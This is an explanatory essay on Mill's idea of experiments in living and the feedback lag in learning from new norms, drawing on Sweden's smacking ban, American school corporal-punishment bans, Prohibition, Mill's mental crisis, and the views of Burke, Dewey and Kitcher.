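# Experiments in living and the time needed to learn from new norms

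## What experiments in living are and why their results come late

An experiment in living is a way of life that people actually try, so that its results can count for or against it. John Stuart Mill made the phrase famous in *On Liberty* (1859). Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, reads him as an empiricist about ethics who thought that ideas about what is good for people are tested by the experience of those who live by them. On this view, moral learning, the improvement of beliefs about what is good or right in response to reasons or experience, depends partly on evidence, which can be slow to arrive. A new way of bringing up children has some effects within months and others only when the children have grown up. A society that changes its rules faster than their slower effects appear may settle on a rule before anyone has seen what it does.

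The rules in question are norms, which are shared rules or expectations about how to act that people back with approval, disapproval or law. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, distinguish a norm, as a shared idea of desirable behaviour, from a statistical average of what people do. Norms need not be written down. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, include rules about how close to stand to someone while talking, along with rules against theft and broken promises.

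### One norm, followed through a lifetime

Raising children without hitting them is a norm recent enough to trace from near its start. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, both at home and at school. About half of Swedish children were regularly smacked in the 1970s, compared with a few per cent in the 2000s, according to *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023), a campaign's summary of the research. In *Physical punishment of children*, Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026) count 70 countries with such bans by July 2026, and 129 where parents may still legally use physical punishment.

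The first results to appear concern behaviour in childhood and adolescence. In one British analysis that Heilmann and colleagues cite, 14-year-olds whose parents had physically punished them in early childhood were 35% more likely than others to report having hit, pushed or shoved someone. Difficult children may attract more punishment, and researchers can't ethically rule this explanation out by assigning parents at random to hit their children. Heilmann and colleagues argue from twin studies and quasi-experiments that the punishment itself does harm. However, *Does spanking harm child development?* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a review that attributed less than 1% of changes in children's outcomes to spanking. Even the early results of this norm are therefore still in dispute nearly half a century after the Swedish law.

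Part of the difficulty is finding a comparison group of similar people living under a different norm. Researchers need one to separate the norm's effects from those of everything else that changed. *The Ethics of Individuality* recounts that Mill, who was learning Greek at three, called his own education "the experiment", but with a single pupil nobody can tell how much of the result came from the method. Comparisons between whole countries are not much better. One comparison of 88 countries found 31% lower rates of physical aggression among young people where bans on corporal punishment were in force. But the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studied bans in schools, found that countries where support for corporal punishment was already low were more likely to ban it, so the countries with bans may have been less violent beforehand.

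Effects on adult schooling, work and crime take another 20 to 30 years to appear. The most careful attempt to measure them, *The Long-Run Effects of Corporal Punishment in Schools* (Petrova, Rao and Wheaton, 2023), concerns schools rather than homes. American states banned corporal punishment in schools at different dates, mostly from the 1970s onwards, and 19 never did. The paper compared people in the states with bans who had been at school before the ban with those who came after it. It then subtracted the difference between the same birth years in states without a ban. The remainder is the effect of the ban if the two sets of states would otherwise have moved in parallel.

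The bans on corporal punishment in schools led on average to less education and more crime in later life, with no effect on mental or physical health. Someone who had read only the research on childhood would probably have predicted the opposite. Petrova and colleagues suspect that schools turned to suspensions and expulsions, which may do more harm. They also found signs that the bans affected students mainly through their classmates, since teachers had only ever hit a small minority of students. They do not argue that their findings justify corporal punishment. Their study is a draft, and its findings about schools may not apply to families.

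An earlier study of the same state bans, by Gershoff, Purtell and Holas, had found no significant effect on juvenile crime. Petrova and colleagues think its data, which ran from 1980 to 1999, ended too soon. Only one state passed a ban in the first half of the 1980s, and the first children never exposed to the practice reach their teens only about a decade after a ban. That delay is an example of feedback lag, the time between adopting a norm and being able to observe its important consequences.

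The effects of childhood on close adult relationships also can't be seen until the child has grown up. Waldinger and Schulz (2016), in *The Long Reach of Nurturing Family Environments*, describe a Minnesota study that followed people from birth into their twenties. Those who were insecurely attached to their mothers at 12 months expressed more negative emotion at 20 or 21 when they discussed conflicts with a romantic partner. *The Long-Term Impact of Family Experiences in Adolescence on Mother–Child Relationships*, which uses 20 years of data from a German project, reports that adults' closeness to their mothers, and their decisions to visit and support them, depended partly on how they had got on with them while growing up.

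By then many of these adults are raising children of their own, and their upbringing shows in how they do it. Research on Chinese families in *Intergenerational transmission of parenting* linked how grandparents had raised their children to how those children became parents themselves, and this in turn to the grandchildren's behaviour. For parenting that combined warmth with consistent rules, affection between the two older generations accounted for part of the link. Few researchers can wait for three generations to grow up, so many ask parents to remember their childhoods. Madden, Domoney and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of parenting*, had 146 mothers and 146 fathers in England describe how their own parents had treated them, and followed the new families for 24 months. This method is faster, but what people recall of their childhood may depend on how their lives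 are going now.

Almost nobody has followed people into old age. Waldinger and Schulz could do so because psychiatrists and social workers had interviewed a group of American adolescent boys and their parents around 1940, for 10 to 12 hours per family. Coders used the interview notes to rate each home, with the lowest ratings for distant, hostile or overly punitive parents. More than 60 years later, interviewers visited 81 of the men, whose average age was almost 81. Those from warmer homes were more secure in their marriages. The sample was small, entirely white and male, and limited to men who were still alive and had a partner. However, *Childhood Parent–Child Relationship, Partner Relationship Closeness, and Depressive Symptoms in Later Life* (Zhou and Qu, 2023) found a similar link among 12,292 Americans aged 51 or older.

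In a British cohort, the association between parental care and later well-being was modest and long-lasting. *Childhood Environment and Mental Wellbeing at Age 60-64 Years* (Stafford, Gale and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,976 people born in one week of March 1946, who at 43 had rated their fathers from memory. Men who rated their fathers one standard deviation more caring than average scored about 2 points higher for well-being at 60 to 64, on a scale with a standard deviation of 8. For women the difference was about 1 point. *Parent–child relationships and offspring's positive mental wellbeing* (Stafford, Kuh and colleagues, 2015) found that members of the same cohort who recalled more care and less psychological control had greater well-being at every age studied (13 to 15, 36, 43 and 60 to 64).

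None of these older people grew up under a ban. Their lives are evidence about warm and harsh parenting in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, and applying that evidence to Sweden's norm is extrapolation. Swedes born in the year of the ban turned 47 in 2026 and will reach 60 in 2039 and 80 in 2059. Other countries did not wait for them to reach old age. By 2009, when the Christian Science Monitor's *In 30 years without spanking, are Swedish children better behaved?* marked the anniversary, 24 had bans, and the oldest children born under the Swedish law were 30.

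### The argument about speed

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that short experience cannot teach anyone how to build or renovate a state, "because the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate". He wrote that a change that does harm at first may prove excellent later, and that a pleasing scheme may end shamefully. He thought government therefore required "more experience than any person can gain in his whole life", and concluded that people should be very slow to pull down institutions that had served for ages.

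A modern version of the worry need not share his attachment to old institutions. It needs one more term, entrenchment, the state in which a norm has become costly or impossible to reverse. The argument then runs:

1. People can gain some moral knowledge only by living under a norm.
2. Important consequences of a norm often come late, after decades or a lifetime.
3. When change is very fast, societies adopt or entrench norms before those consequences appear.
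4. Therefore very fast change loses some of this moral knowledge, or delivers it too late to use.

The word "some" in the opening premise matters because people can conclude that hitting a child is wrong without a 60-year follow-up. Legislators who banned corporal punishment acted largely on moral grounds, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge, and Heilmann and colleagues appeal to children's rights as well as to health. Experience adds knowledge of what the new practice turns into, for instance whether a school that stops paddling starts to send more children home. Mill, and later the pragmatists, who test ideas by the consequences of acting on them, defend the stronger claim that living under a norm teaches things that argument cannot. The histories of small communities that tried new ways of life are evidence on whether it does so in practice.

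How long the important consequences take to appear is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from norm to norm. The best evidence comes from society-wide reforms that people judged soon after they began and again much later, and from randomised trials in which researchers followed participants for decades. The delay would matter much less if early results usually predicted late ones.

Every experiment in living begins before its results are known, so adopting a norm early cannot be the problem by itself. The harm comes when everyone adopts the norm at once and no comparison group remains, when another change replaces it before its effects show, or when it has become entrenched by the time bad results appear. Mathematical models and simulated societies can isolate these mechanisms. Studies of AI use are relevant to a more specific fear, that AI will bring new norms faster than anyone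 can judge them.

### What learning from a norm requires

People can learn from a new norm only if practices vary, enough time passes, the results are observed honestly, and the change can be reversed. The Swedish case met the first condition rather well. Sweden introduced its ban first, other countries followed over decades, and many still have no ban, so researchers can still compare people who live with and without one. The case has only partly met the condition of time, because nobody born under the ban has grown old yet.

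It is hard to observe the results of a new norm honestly, as the dispute over Sweden's smacking ban shows. The Swedish government commissioned regular independent research on the ban, according to Children Are Unbeatable!'s *The experience of countries that have outlawed all physical punishment*, a campaign page that judges the results overwhelmingly positive. Durrant's *A Generation Without Smacking* assessed the ban's impact after 20 years. The Christian Institute's *Sweden's smacking ban* went back to her sources and drew opposite conclusions. It reported that attitudes had changed far more before 1979 than after it, and that cases of physical child abuse classed as criminal assaults had risen by 489% between 1981 and 1994. A rise in recorded assaults can mean more violence or more willingness to report it. Heilmann and colleagues, responding to the worry that bans turn parents into criminals,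 note that reported incidents rose at first in Sweden and New Zealand while the proportion of prosecutions held steady or fell. That pattern is consistent with more reporting but doesn't rule out more violence. Both sides had a cause to promote, and the crime figures alone are not enough to show which is right.

A parliament can repeal a law in a day, but a norm may be much harder to undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Child-rearing norms may also persist because, if people tend to raise children as their own parents raised them, the second generation helps to entrench the norm at about the age when researchers can first measure its effects on adults. *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* gives the ability to go back a larger role. It bases political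 justification on experimentation and people's ability to reject what has been tried, whereas other theories base it on reasons that everyone shares.

The need to wait for results differs from the more familiar claim that people need time to think about new norms, because better or quicker thinkers could not shorten the wait. In 1985, no amount of reflection could have revealed how Swedes born in 1979 would treat their own children, because they were six years old. Reflection can still produce a forecast, and a good one may be worth acting on. It can also get more out of old records, as Waldinger and Schulz did with interviews from around 1940.

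Reflection also has weaknesses of its own. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) argues that social power and hierarchy bias moral principles, and that methods remote from lived experience often miss this bias. Her historical case is the American movement to abolish slavery, in which traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective.

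## Mill's case for testing ways of life by living them

Mill's defence of experiments in living starts from human fallibility. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that people should let others voice opinions they think false, because they may be wrong themselves. The third chapter extends this argument to conduct. Mill argues that as long as people are imperfect, they should tolerate different "experiments of living", and the worth of a way of life should be "proved practically" by anyone who cares to try it.

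He did not conclude that people should start from nothing. It would be absurd, he wrote, to live as if experience had so far shown nothing about which ways of living are better, and young people should learn what earlier generations have found out. Custom is "presumptive evidence" of what experience has taught other people, so it deserves some deference. Burke could have agreed with that much. But Mill gave three reasons for not simply obeying custom:

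1. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it.
2. They may have read it correctly, and the custom may still not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual.
3. Even if the custom is good and suits him, a person who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging or choosing.

Mill's point about practice comes from his view that choosing for oneself is part of a good life, and it has little to do with evidence. He thought a person's own way of arranging his existence is best "because it is his own mode", and he would have defended eccentrics even if nobody had learned anything from them. The chapter also argues that people can learn from such lives, and a reader can accept that argument without sharing Mill's enthusiasm for individuality.

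Mill addressed his argument to people who have no wish to be unusual themselves, suggesting that they might learn something from those who are. He admitted that few experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, and nobody can pick out those few beforehand. He therefore wanted the freest possible scope for uncustomary things, so that it might "in time appear which of these are fit to be converted into customs". His argument depends on allowing time for results to appear. If most experiments are no improvement, a society has to try them and judge the results before adopting any of them widely. A society that turns novelties into customs sooner gets variety but doesn't learn which ones were worth adopting.

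Mill never said how much time an experiment in living needs. He came closest in chapter 4, where an imagined opponent argues that a moral truth is established once people have tested it for long enough, so society could forbid drunkenness or idleness without hindering any genuinely new experiment. Mill did not deny that experience could settle such questions, but he replied that no actual public limits its censorship to what universal experience has condemned, and that most people condemn whatever differs from their own habits. He added that a bad example should do more good than harm, because onlookers see the painful consequences along with the conduct. This is plausible for drunkenness but much less so for a practice that is pleasant for 20 years and harmful afterwards, because onlookers would not see the harm until those 20 years had passed.

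Mill also worried about everyone changing at once. He thought the pressure to conform in Europe would not stop people from changing: "It proscribes singularity, but it does not preclude change, provided all change together." His example was fashion, which may change twice a year while everyone still dresses alike. People who all change at once lose what would now be called a comparison group. Mill wrote that people generally first notice the faults of their own type by seeing how someone else differs from them. He credited Europe's progress wholly to its variety of paths, but his evidence was a sweeping contrast with a "stationary" China, which is a weak test of the claim. He warned that people who stop seeing diversity soon become unable to conceive of it, which is a kind of entrenchment.

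### Mill's own upbringing as the test

*On Liberty* contains little about how living a certain way could show whether it is a good way to live. Anderson finds an example in Mill's own life. Mill's father, James Mill, brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if it is greater. According to the theory of mind behind this education, teachers should train a child to strongly associate pleasure with whatever benefits everyone and pain with whatever harms them. A person trained this way should be happy working for the general good.

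Mill, born in May 1806, first read Bentham in the winter of 1821, when he was 15. He decided to be a reformer of the world, and for some years he congratulated himself on the certainty of a happy life. In the autumn of 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at that instant. He answered no and, as he recalled in his *Autobiography*, "I seemed to have nothing left to live for."

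Bentham's ideas did not help Mill recover. Mill still believed that sympathy with other people was among the surest sources of happiness, but knowing that a feeling would make him happy did not produce the feeling. He came to think that constant analysis had worn away the associations his teachers had built. He first felt relief within about half a year, when a passage in a French memoir about the death of the writer's father moved him to tears. He had several relapses, some lasting many months. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems seemed to him to cultivate the feelings his education had neglected. He now believed that people find happiness by aiming at something else, and that the feelings need training as much as the intellect.

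Anderson treats this episode as an experiment that counted against a conception of the good. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes her account of the crucial test. A conception of the good must give the person an understanding of herself that is "personally compelling", and it must be able to explain and resolve her predicament, including "the reasons for crisis and for recovery from it". Bentham's conception failed on both counts. Mill's later view, which ranks some pleasures above others in quality, did better because it could explain why someone trained to analyse and to promote pleasure in general might become emotionally empty, and why poetry helped.

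Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, sets out a rival reading of this evidence, on which Mill's crisis did not refute the view that pleasure is the good. On this reading, Mill stopped getting pleasure from politics and later got it from love and poetry. Clark rejects this reading because Mill felt he had discovered needs that his education had neglected. He takes Mill to be a perfectionist, someone who thinks the good life consists in developing human capacities. Mill gives the rival reading some support, though, because he wrote that he never wavered in the conviction that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct.

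Mill's breakdown also has more ordinary explanations. He described his state at the start as a dullness of nerves to which everybody is occasionally liable, and the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* connects the breakdown partly with a hard year spent editing Bentham. The only full account is Mill's own, written more than 25 years later. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, points out that Mill later cut words from his 1853–54 draft that gave emotional colour to his relationship with his father. The crisis looks like fair evidence that Mill's education left something out, but it is weaker evidence against Bentham's theory of the good, and weaker still for any one replacement.

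The test was also slow. About 17 years passed between Mill's first Greek lessons and his breakdown, and another two before reading Wordsworth completed his recovery. The public could not read about it until the *Autobiography* appeared in 1873, after his death and some 64 years after the lessons began. Anyone who had assessed the experiment when Mill was 18 would have found a brilliant and apparently happy young reformer and called it a success.

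### Experiments that groups run and never finish

On Anderson's reading, an experiment in living involves one person and reaches a conclusion. In *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015), Ryan Muldoon describes experiments that groups carry out together and never complete. In the passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon argues that larger experiments explore conceptions of the right, meaning the rules by which people with different values live together, as well as conceptions of the good. A commune that shares childcare, for example, finds out whether its members are happier and whether, after some years, they can accept the division of duties as fair.

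Muldoon thinks such experiments can reveal why some existing arrangements work so well and suggest new ones. He also reads Mill as holding that a society can justify its arrangements better when fewer of its members agree about what a good life is. Presumably this is because a rule that survives among people who want different things has passed a harder test than one that suits people who are all alike. As Schliesser understands the idea, a group's survival isn't enough to justify its practice, and how it survives also matters a great deal. He finds an early version of this collective kind of experiment in Robert Owen's mill village at New Lanark.

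If the process never ends, a result that arrives after 60 years still counts, provided that people can still act on it. But Muldoon's account also depends on good innovations spreading because they are good. Syndicate's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a symposium on his later book, describes him as optimistic that successful small-scale innovations will catch on outside the communities that tried them. A practice can also catch on because it is cheap or fashionable, or because its early results are good, and it may then be everywhere before anyone has seen its later results.

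### Experiments in right and wrong

In *Moral Experiments*, a draft paper, Popper and Hänni (2023) argue that action can teach people morality itself, not only facts about a norm's effects that they then judge by moral beliefs they already had. In their example, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unfortunate new dress. You would usually lie, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes, just as you predicted. Even though everything happened as you expected, you may find that you no longer think telling the truth was the wrong choice.

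Popper and Hänni call this a moral experiment and distinguish it from an experiment in living, which they regard as largely factual and usually larger in scale. An experiment in living might test whether people similar to you are happier in a certain profession. A moral experiment tests whether a kind of act is wrong, and its data are mostly the moral intuitions a person has when doing it. The distinction is not sharp, because either kind of experiment can make someone aware of a consideration they had overlooked, such as mercy.

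Imagining a case may not teach the same lesson as living through it. Popper and Hänni point out that a person can stop thinking about an imaginary dilemma and nobody gets hurt, so there is less pressure to get the answer right. They also cite an experiment in which participants believed they were choosing between shocking one mouse and letting five receive shocks. These participants were more willing to shock the one than people who only imagined the choice. The experiment shows that people act differently when a choice seems real, but not that they learn anything from it, and Popper and Hänni know of no experiment on that question.

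They take seriously a harder version of the objection, that someone who can describe every possible result of a moral experiment and what each would teach him can often draw the lesson without running it. Their best reply is that people build thought experiments out of the moral concepts they already have, but in real situations, which are messier, they may have to notice something they had no concept for. I think this is a reason to expect surprises from experience, though it doesn't show how common they are.

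When the lesson arrives also affects what it is worth. In an example adapted from Popper and Hänni, a woman has 10,000 days to live and thinks it equally likely that eating meat is wrong and that it is fine. Each day she tosses a coin to decide whether to eat it, and a right choice is worth 100 units more than a wrong one. On day *T* she can take a class in butchering a chicken that will settle the question for her. The coin already gives her the right answer half the time, so the class gains her 50 units for each remaining day:

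value of the class = 50 × (10,000 − *T*)

On day 1,000 the class is worth 450,000 units, and on day 9,000 only 50,000. The draft's figure of 100 units gained per day is too high, because the coin would have been right on some days anyway, but the value falls with time in the same way. A feedback lag has the same effect as taking the class late. A lesson about upbringing is worth little to someone who learns it at 60, but it may be worth a lot to a society that will go on raising children for centuries, unless that society has by then adopted a different norm.

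Other people can learn from a moral experiment without using it up, and it is hard to stop them. These two features make moral experimentation what economists call a public good, which people supply too little of when they bear the burden themselves. Popper and Hänni conclude that society should share that burden, for instance by punishing moral pioneers more lightly and by waiting longer before legislating on new fields such as gene editing and AI. They make an exception for experiments that would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe.

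An experiment in living may wrong somebody, because a person can learn much from an act about whether it is wrong only if there is a fair chance that it is. Popper and Hänni reply that someone who refuses to experiment will do more harm later through ignorance. But the person wronged today is often not the one spared later, and has not agreed to the exchange. They also make a milder suggestion, that people put themselves in unfamiliar positions of responsibility and learn from what happens. This avoids some of the difficulty.

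They also concede that intuitions can share a bias, in which case ten experiments provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Many slaveholders lived with slavery every day and felt nothing wrong, a failure that Anderson examines in her work on emancipation. But intuitions form quickly. A parent who hits a child may feel at once that it was wrong, however fast society is changing, but must wait decades to see what sort of adult the child becomes. The argument about speed therefore applies mainly to experiments in living.

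### When the neighbours disapprove

People who test a way of life for decades have to withstand other people's opinions of it. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, argues that Mill's protections for experiments in living are less secure than they look. Mill opposed both social and legal coercion, but he allowed people to criticise a way of life, avoid those who practise it and warn others about them. Swan imagines a small town where a man openly takes up a practice that most of his neighbours think immoral. Some want to gather outside his house to bang pots and shout ridicule, and others want to ostracise him until he stops. A third group would reason with him privately, and a fourth would keep away and advise their friends to do the same.

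Mill would have to condemn the mob and the organised ostracism, but permit the private arguments and the avoidance. Yet if enough people avoid John, each within his rights, he is as isolated as if they had planned it, and he may give in without changing his mind. Mill's followers can't easily discourage the neighbours, because pressure on them threatens their individuality too. Swan thinks the solution is to ask whether people respect John's individuality, rather than whether they end up undermining it. By this test, a neighbour who argues honestly respects him even if he gives in, and one who deliberately misleads him does not, even if he isn't fooled.

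This may settle who has behaved badly, but polite avoidance can still undermine the experiment. If it makes John stop after a year, nobody finds out what the practice would have done over 20. If he carries on and becomes miserable, an observer can't easily tell whether the practice or the loneliness caused it. Slow experiments are the most vulnerable, because the people running them must put up with disapproval for longest before they have any results to show.

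Swan also questions whether experimenters should want complete shelter from criticism. Mill complained that people follow custom without thinking, and new ways of life can go unexamined too. Some criticism might improve an experiment, or at least make the experimenter think about why he is doing it.

### Children and whole societies

A more basic limit comes from Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. He gave complete freedom only to conduct that affects nobody else, or affects only adults who accept it. Many of the norms that take longest to show results don't meet this condition. Parents who try a new way of raising a child are experimenting on someone who can't consent. A law that changes how everyone raises children also binds adults who object to it.

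Anderson uses Mill's own education as the model of an experiment in living, but Mill's father chose it for him when he was a small boy, so the freedom that *On Liberty* gives to adults does not cover it. Mill wrote that the existing generation controls both the training and the whole circumstances of the next. He used this as an argument against coercing adults, since society had already had their entire childhood to make them reasonable. He did not explain there how a generation should find out whether the training it gives is any good.

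Mill's principle does not forbid such experiments. He held that when conduct affects other people's interests, whether interference would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". For Sweden's 1979 ban on smacking, that discussion would have to weigh harm to children against interference with parents, but most of the evidence would not exist for decades. Mill trusted majority opinion more on duties to others than on private conduct, because on duties to others people need only judge how some conduct would affect themselves. This reason fails when the conduct affects children, because the voters are adults judging effects on children, who cannot give their own account until they have grown up.

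His points about evidence still apply to these norms. Lawmakers are fallible, custom is only presumptive evidence, and results take time to appear. But an adult who joins an unusual community can usually leave it, whereas a child cannot leave an upbringing and a citizen cannot easily escape a national law. Experiments with upbringing or law need someone other than the experimenter to watch for harm, and a way to stop if it appears. Mill's permission for private eccentricity provides neither. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, addressed the public side of the problem by treating policies as hypotheses to be tested.

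## Moral inquiry as experiment in Dewey and Kitcher, and two objections

John Dewey (1859–1952) saw the United States change from a country of farms and small towns into an industrial power, and he thought its inherited morality suited conditions that had disappeared. He also thought the philosophical search for one supreme moral principle offered little help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he wanted to replace that search with a method for improving value judgments. In this method, people act on a judgment about what is good or right, look at the consequences, and revise the judgment if they don't value what they find.

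The method depends on a difference between valuing something and judging it valuable. A baby values milk simply by liking it and reaching for it. People make a value judgment when they ask whether to go on valuing something. Dewey treated such judgments as predictions that experience can test: if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow, and people will value those consequences. A value judgment can therefore fail because the consequences don't follow, or because they follow but people don't value them.

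### Prohibition as a test of a value judgment

The American ban on alcohol, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, fits Dewey's steps well, though he did not build his theory on it. He thought that people act mostly from habit, that the most important habits are customs they share with a group, and that they start to reflect when a habit stops working. Drinking was such a custom, and by the early 20th century its effects on health, work and family life had convinced many Americans that it had to change.

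At this stage people know that something is wrong but still have to work out what. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a history of drinking in Western societies, describes how theories of hereditary degeneration lost scientific influence in this period, so the debate about drinking turned back to alcohol itself. Reformers who blamed alcohol had reason to ban it, but would have tried something else if they had blamed poverty.

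The diagnosis leads to a hypothesis, which in Dewey's form would be that if the country stops the making and sale of alcohol, drunkenness and disease will fall, and Americans will value the result. People can first test such an idea in their heads. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey called deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal" of possible actions, which lets people foresee some failures without suffering them and reject an action before it becomes "irrevocable". People who carefully rehearsed the alcohol ban might have predicted the smugglers, but it would have been harder to predict how ordinary drinkers would feel about the ban after ten years.

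The first part of the hypothesis held up fairly well. In the early years of Prohibition, problem drinking fell substantially, as did reported deaths from liver cirrhosis and hospital admissions for alcoholism, according to a commission quoted in *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. The second part failed, though an observer who counted only cirrhosis deaths would have missed this and called the experiment a success. Many Americans experienced the ban as "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom", and the country repealed it.

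However, repeal is an imperfect measure of what people valued. *Alcohol as cultural asset* attributes it mainly to the Depression, when legal alcohol offered the government a source of tax revenue. Early observers also found the results hard to interpret. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), a British editorial, described watching "the great experiment" from abroad as a duty. Two years into Prohibition, some people reported illicit stills everywhere and more violent crime, while others pointed out that prohibition candidates kept winning elections and that the asylums held fewer patients.

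Dewey thought that a failed solution should make people reconsider the problem, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when a treatment doesn't work. Americans did little to reconsider the problem of alcohol. After rejecting one remedy, they generally ignored alcohol-related problems from the 1930s to the 1960s instead of looking for other remedies, which shows that people can live through an experiment and still learn the wrong thing from it.

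### Why every verdict is provisional

Prohibition's supporters wanted a sober country, and the ban was their means of getting one. Dewey argued that nobody can judge an end like this before knowing what it takes to reach it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is standing on the other side. Once she works out what reaching the lake would take, she no longer wants to go. Similarly, Americans learned that a sober country came with policing and a loss of freedom, and they had to decide whether they wanted all three together.

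Critics object that this makes everything valuable only as a means to something else, and that reasoning needs some final end to stop at. The woman, after all, changes her plan because she doesn't want to get hurt. Dewey accepted that people always rely on some things they simply hold dear while they deliberate. But he denied that those things are permanently beyond question, because people can examine them later, perhaps as a result of what they did this time. An experiment may therefore change the standards by which people judge it, which gives the theory much of its appeal but also causes its most serious difficulty.

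Even a well-tested judgment stays provisional. The consequences of a practice change with circumstances, so a rule for raising children that worked on farms may not work in cities. People also don't know the results of trials nobody has run, so a norm can satisfy everyone who lives under it and still be worse than an alternative they have never seen.

The longest delays come from Dewey's requirement that people judge a norm by its widest consequences for everyone. He recognised three sources of evidence: what people want on reflection, what others demand of them, and what observers approve or disapprove of. New regrets, complaints and disapproval all count against a norm, although he warned that some complaints are unreasonable and some regrets come from old habits that resist change. If only the people who chose a norm mattered, the inquiry might need just a few years for their regrets to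 appear. When the norm affects children, the inquiry has to wait until they are old enough to complain.

A Swedish alcohol policy shows how much this can add. In 1967–68, two regions made strong beer easier to buy for people aged 16 to 20. Teenagers who drank the beer knew within an evening whether they liked it. Thern, Carslake and colleagues (*The effect of increased alcohol availability on alcohol-related health problems*, 2017) followed people up to the age of 42 to find out whether the policy had affected children who were in the womb at the time. They used records on 363,286 children born between 1965 and 1971, and compared the exposed children with those born elsewhere in Sweden and with those born before and after the trial.

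Dewey relied on democracy for much of the feedback. Free speech lets people tell officials what a policy has done to them, and elections let them remove officials who don't respond. This works best for effects that appear within a term or two. If a school reform causes harm that appears only when the students are 40, the minister responsible will probably have retired decades earlier.

### Kitcher's fifty thousand years of experiments

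Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who has taken up Dewey's approach, thinks people were running moral experiments long before anyone described them that way. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that humans invented ethics and have been working it out together for most of the history of the species. In *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), he uses Mill's phrase "experiments of living" for what different societies did over tens of thousands of years. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), he says the project is at least fifty thousand years old.

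Kitcher's account begins with ancestors who lived somewhat as chimpanzees and bonobos do now. They could live in groups because they were psychological altruists, meaning that they adjusted their wishes and intentions to those they perceived in others, without expecting anything in return. But their altruism was unreliable. One animal would ignore what another wanted, a conflict would follow, and the group would spend a long time making peace. Kitcher calls these episodes altruism failures. He thinks ethics began when people learned to restrain their behaviour in advance and agreed on rules. The first rules were probably commands to share and not to start fights. For about the first 80% of the history of ethics, small bands worked out such rules together. Groups whose rules worked better tended to do better and to pass them on, a process that mathematical models of competition between groups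 are meant to describe.

Kitcher calls ethics a social technology and defines its progress the way people define progress in other technologies. Transport improves when people can travel faster or reach new places, even if nobody has a perfect transport system in mind. Ethics improves when it serves its functions better, and its first function was to remedy altruism failures. New solutions create new functions, as cars created a need for traffic signals. The division of labor, for instance, gave people larger ambitions, and ethics gained the function of widening what a human life can contain. The two functions can conflict, because arrangements that let talented people flourish may leave others with less. Kitcher would give priority to the original function, and proposes that everyone should have an equal chance of a worthwhile life.

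Kitcher thinks a moral statement is true if people would keep the rule it expresses through an indefinite series of further improvements. He does not think people make progress by discovering existing moral truths. He treats progress similarly in his later book, *Moral Progress* (2021). Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the book's 11 principles. One is that a change is progressive if and only if an indefinitely long sequence of justified resolutions would retain it. A resolution is justified if people would endorse it in an ideal conversation that represents everyone with a stake, uses the best available information, and includes real engagement with one another's wishes.

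On this definition, no finite period of living under a norm can prove that adopting it was progress. Fifty good years are evidence that people would keep the norm, but a complaint nobody foresaw may still arise later. Mere survival is weaker evidence, because Kitcher's test is whether people would keep the norm while solving their problems well, and those living under a norm can find it hard to tell whether it is good or just entrenched.

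The history is the weaker part of Kitcher's case. He admits that for some steps he can explain only how ethics could have developed, because the evidence is too thin to show how it did. The review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that norms may have begun for other reasons, such as avoiding parasites or not disgusting the people one eats with. If so, remedying altruism failures was not their original function, and Kitcher's measure of progress loses part of its basis. The review also raises the question of why fulfilling an original function should be good, which remains even for someone who accepts the entire prehistory.

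Kitcher's history also gives less support to slow change than its length suggests. He thinks that progress has been rare and that people typically made it blindly. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, long enough for anyone to observe its effects. According to Kellogg, Kitcher thinks past moral progress was unnecessarily slow and that a better method would have made it quicker and more thorough. The argument about speed needs only the claim that some evidence can't arrive early, and it would be a mistake to add that societies with plenty of time usually used it well.

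### Wrongs that need no trial

An obvious objection to the pragmatists is that nobody should have to try cruelty to find out whether it is wrong. For many other questions too, a good argument, or the word of someone who has suffered, seems to be enough. Dewey's official position looks vulnerable to this objection, because he held that argument can at best make a value judgment plausible, and that people must then act on it and see how they value the results.

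Suppose a man laughs at the victims of an earthquake. A sympathetic person hates this at once, without checking whether the laughter made anybody's suffering worse. Dewey thought such a reaction could still be justified, because pleasure in other people's pain tends to lead to cruelty, and each indulgence strengthens the trait. The sympathetic person needs no new experiment, since people have long experience of what cruel people do. Similarly, a person's testimony about life under some practice can be understood as a report on the results of a trial that has already taken place. Slavery needed no further test, because enslaved people already knew what it was like, though those with power over them seldom listened.

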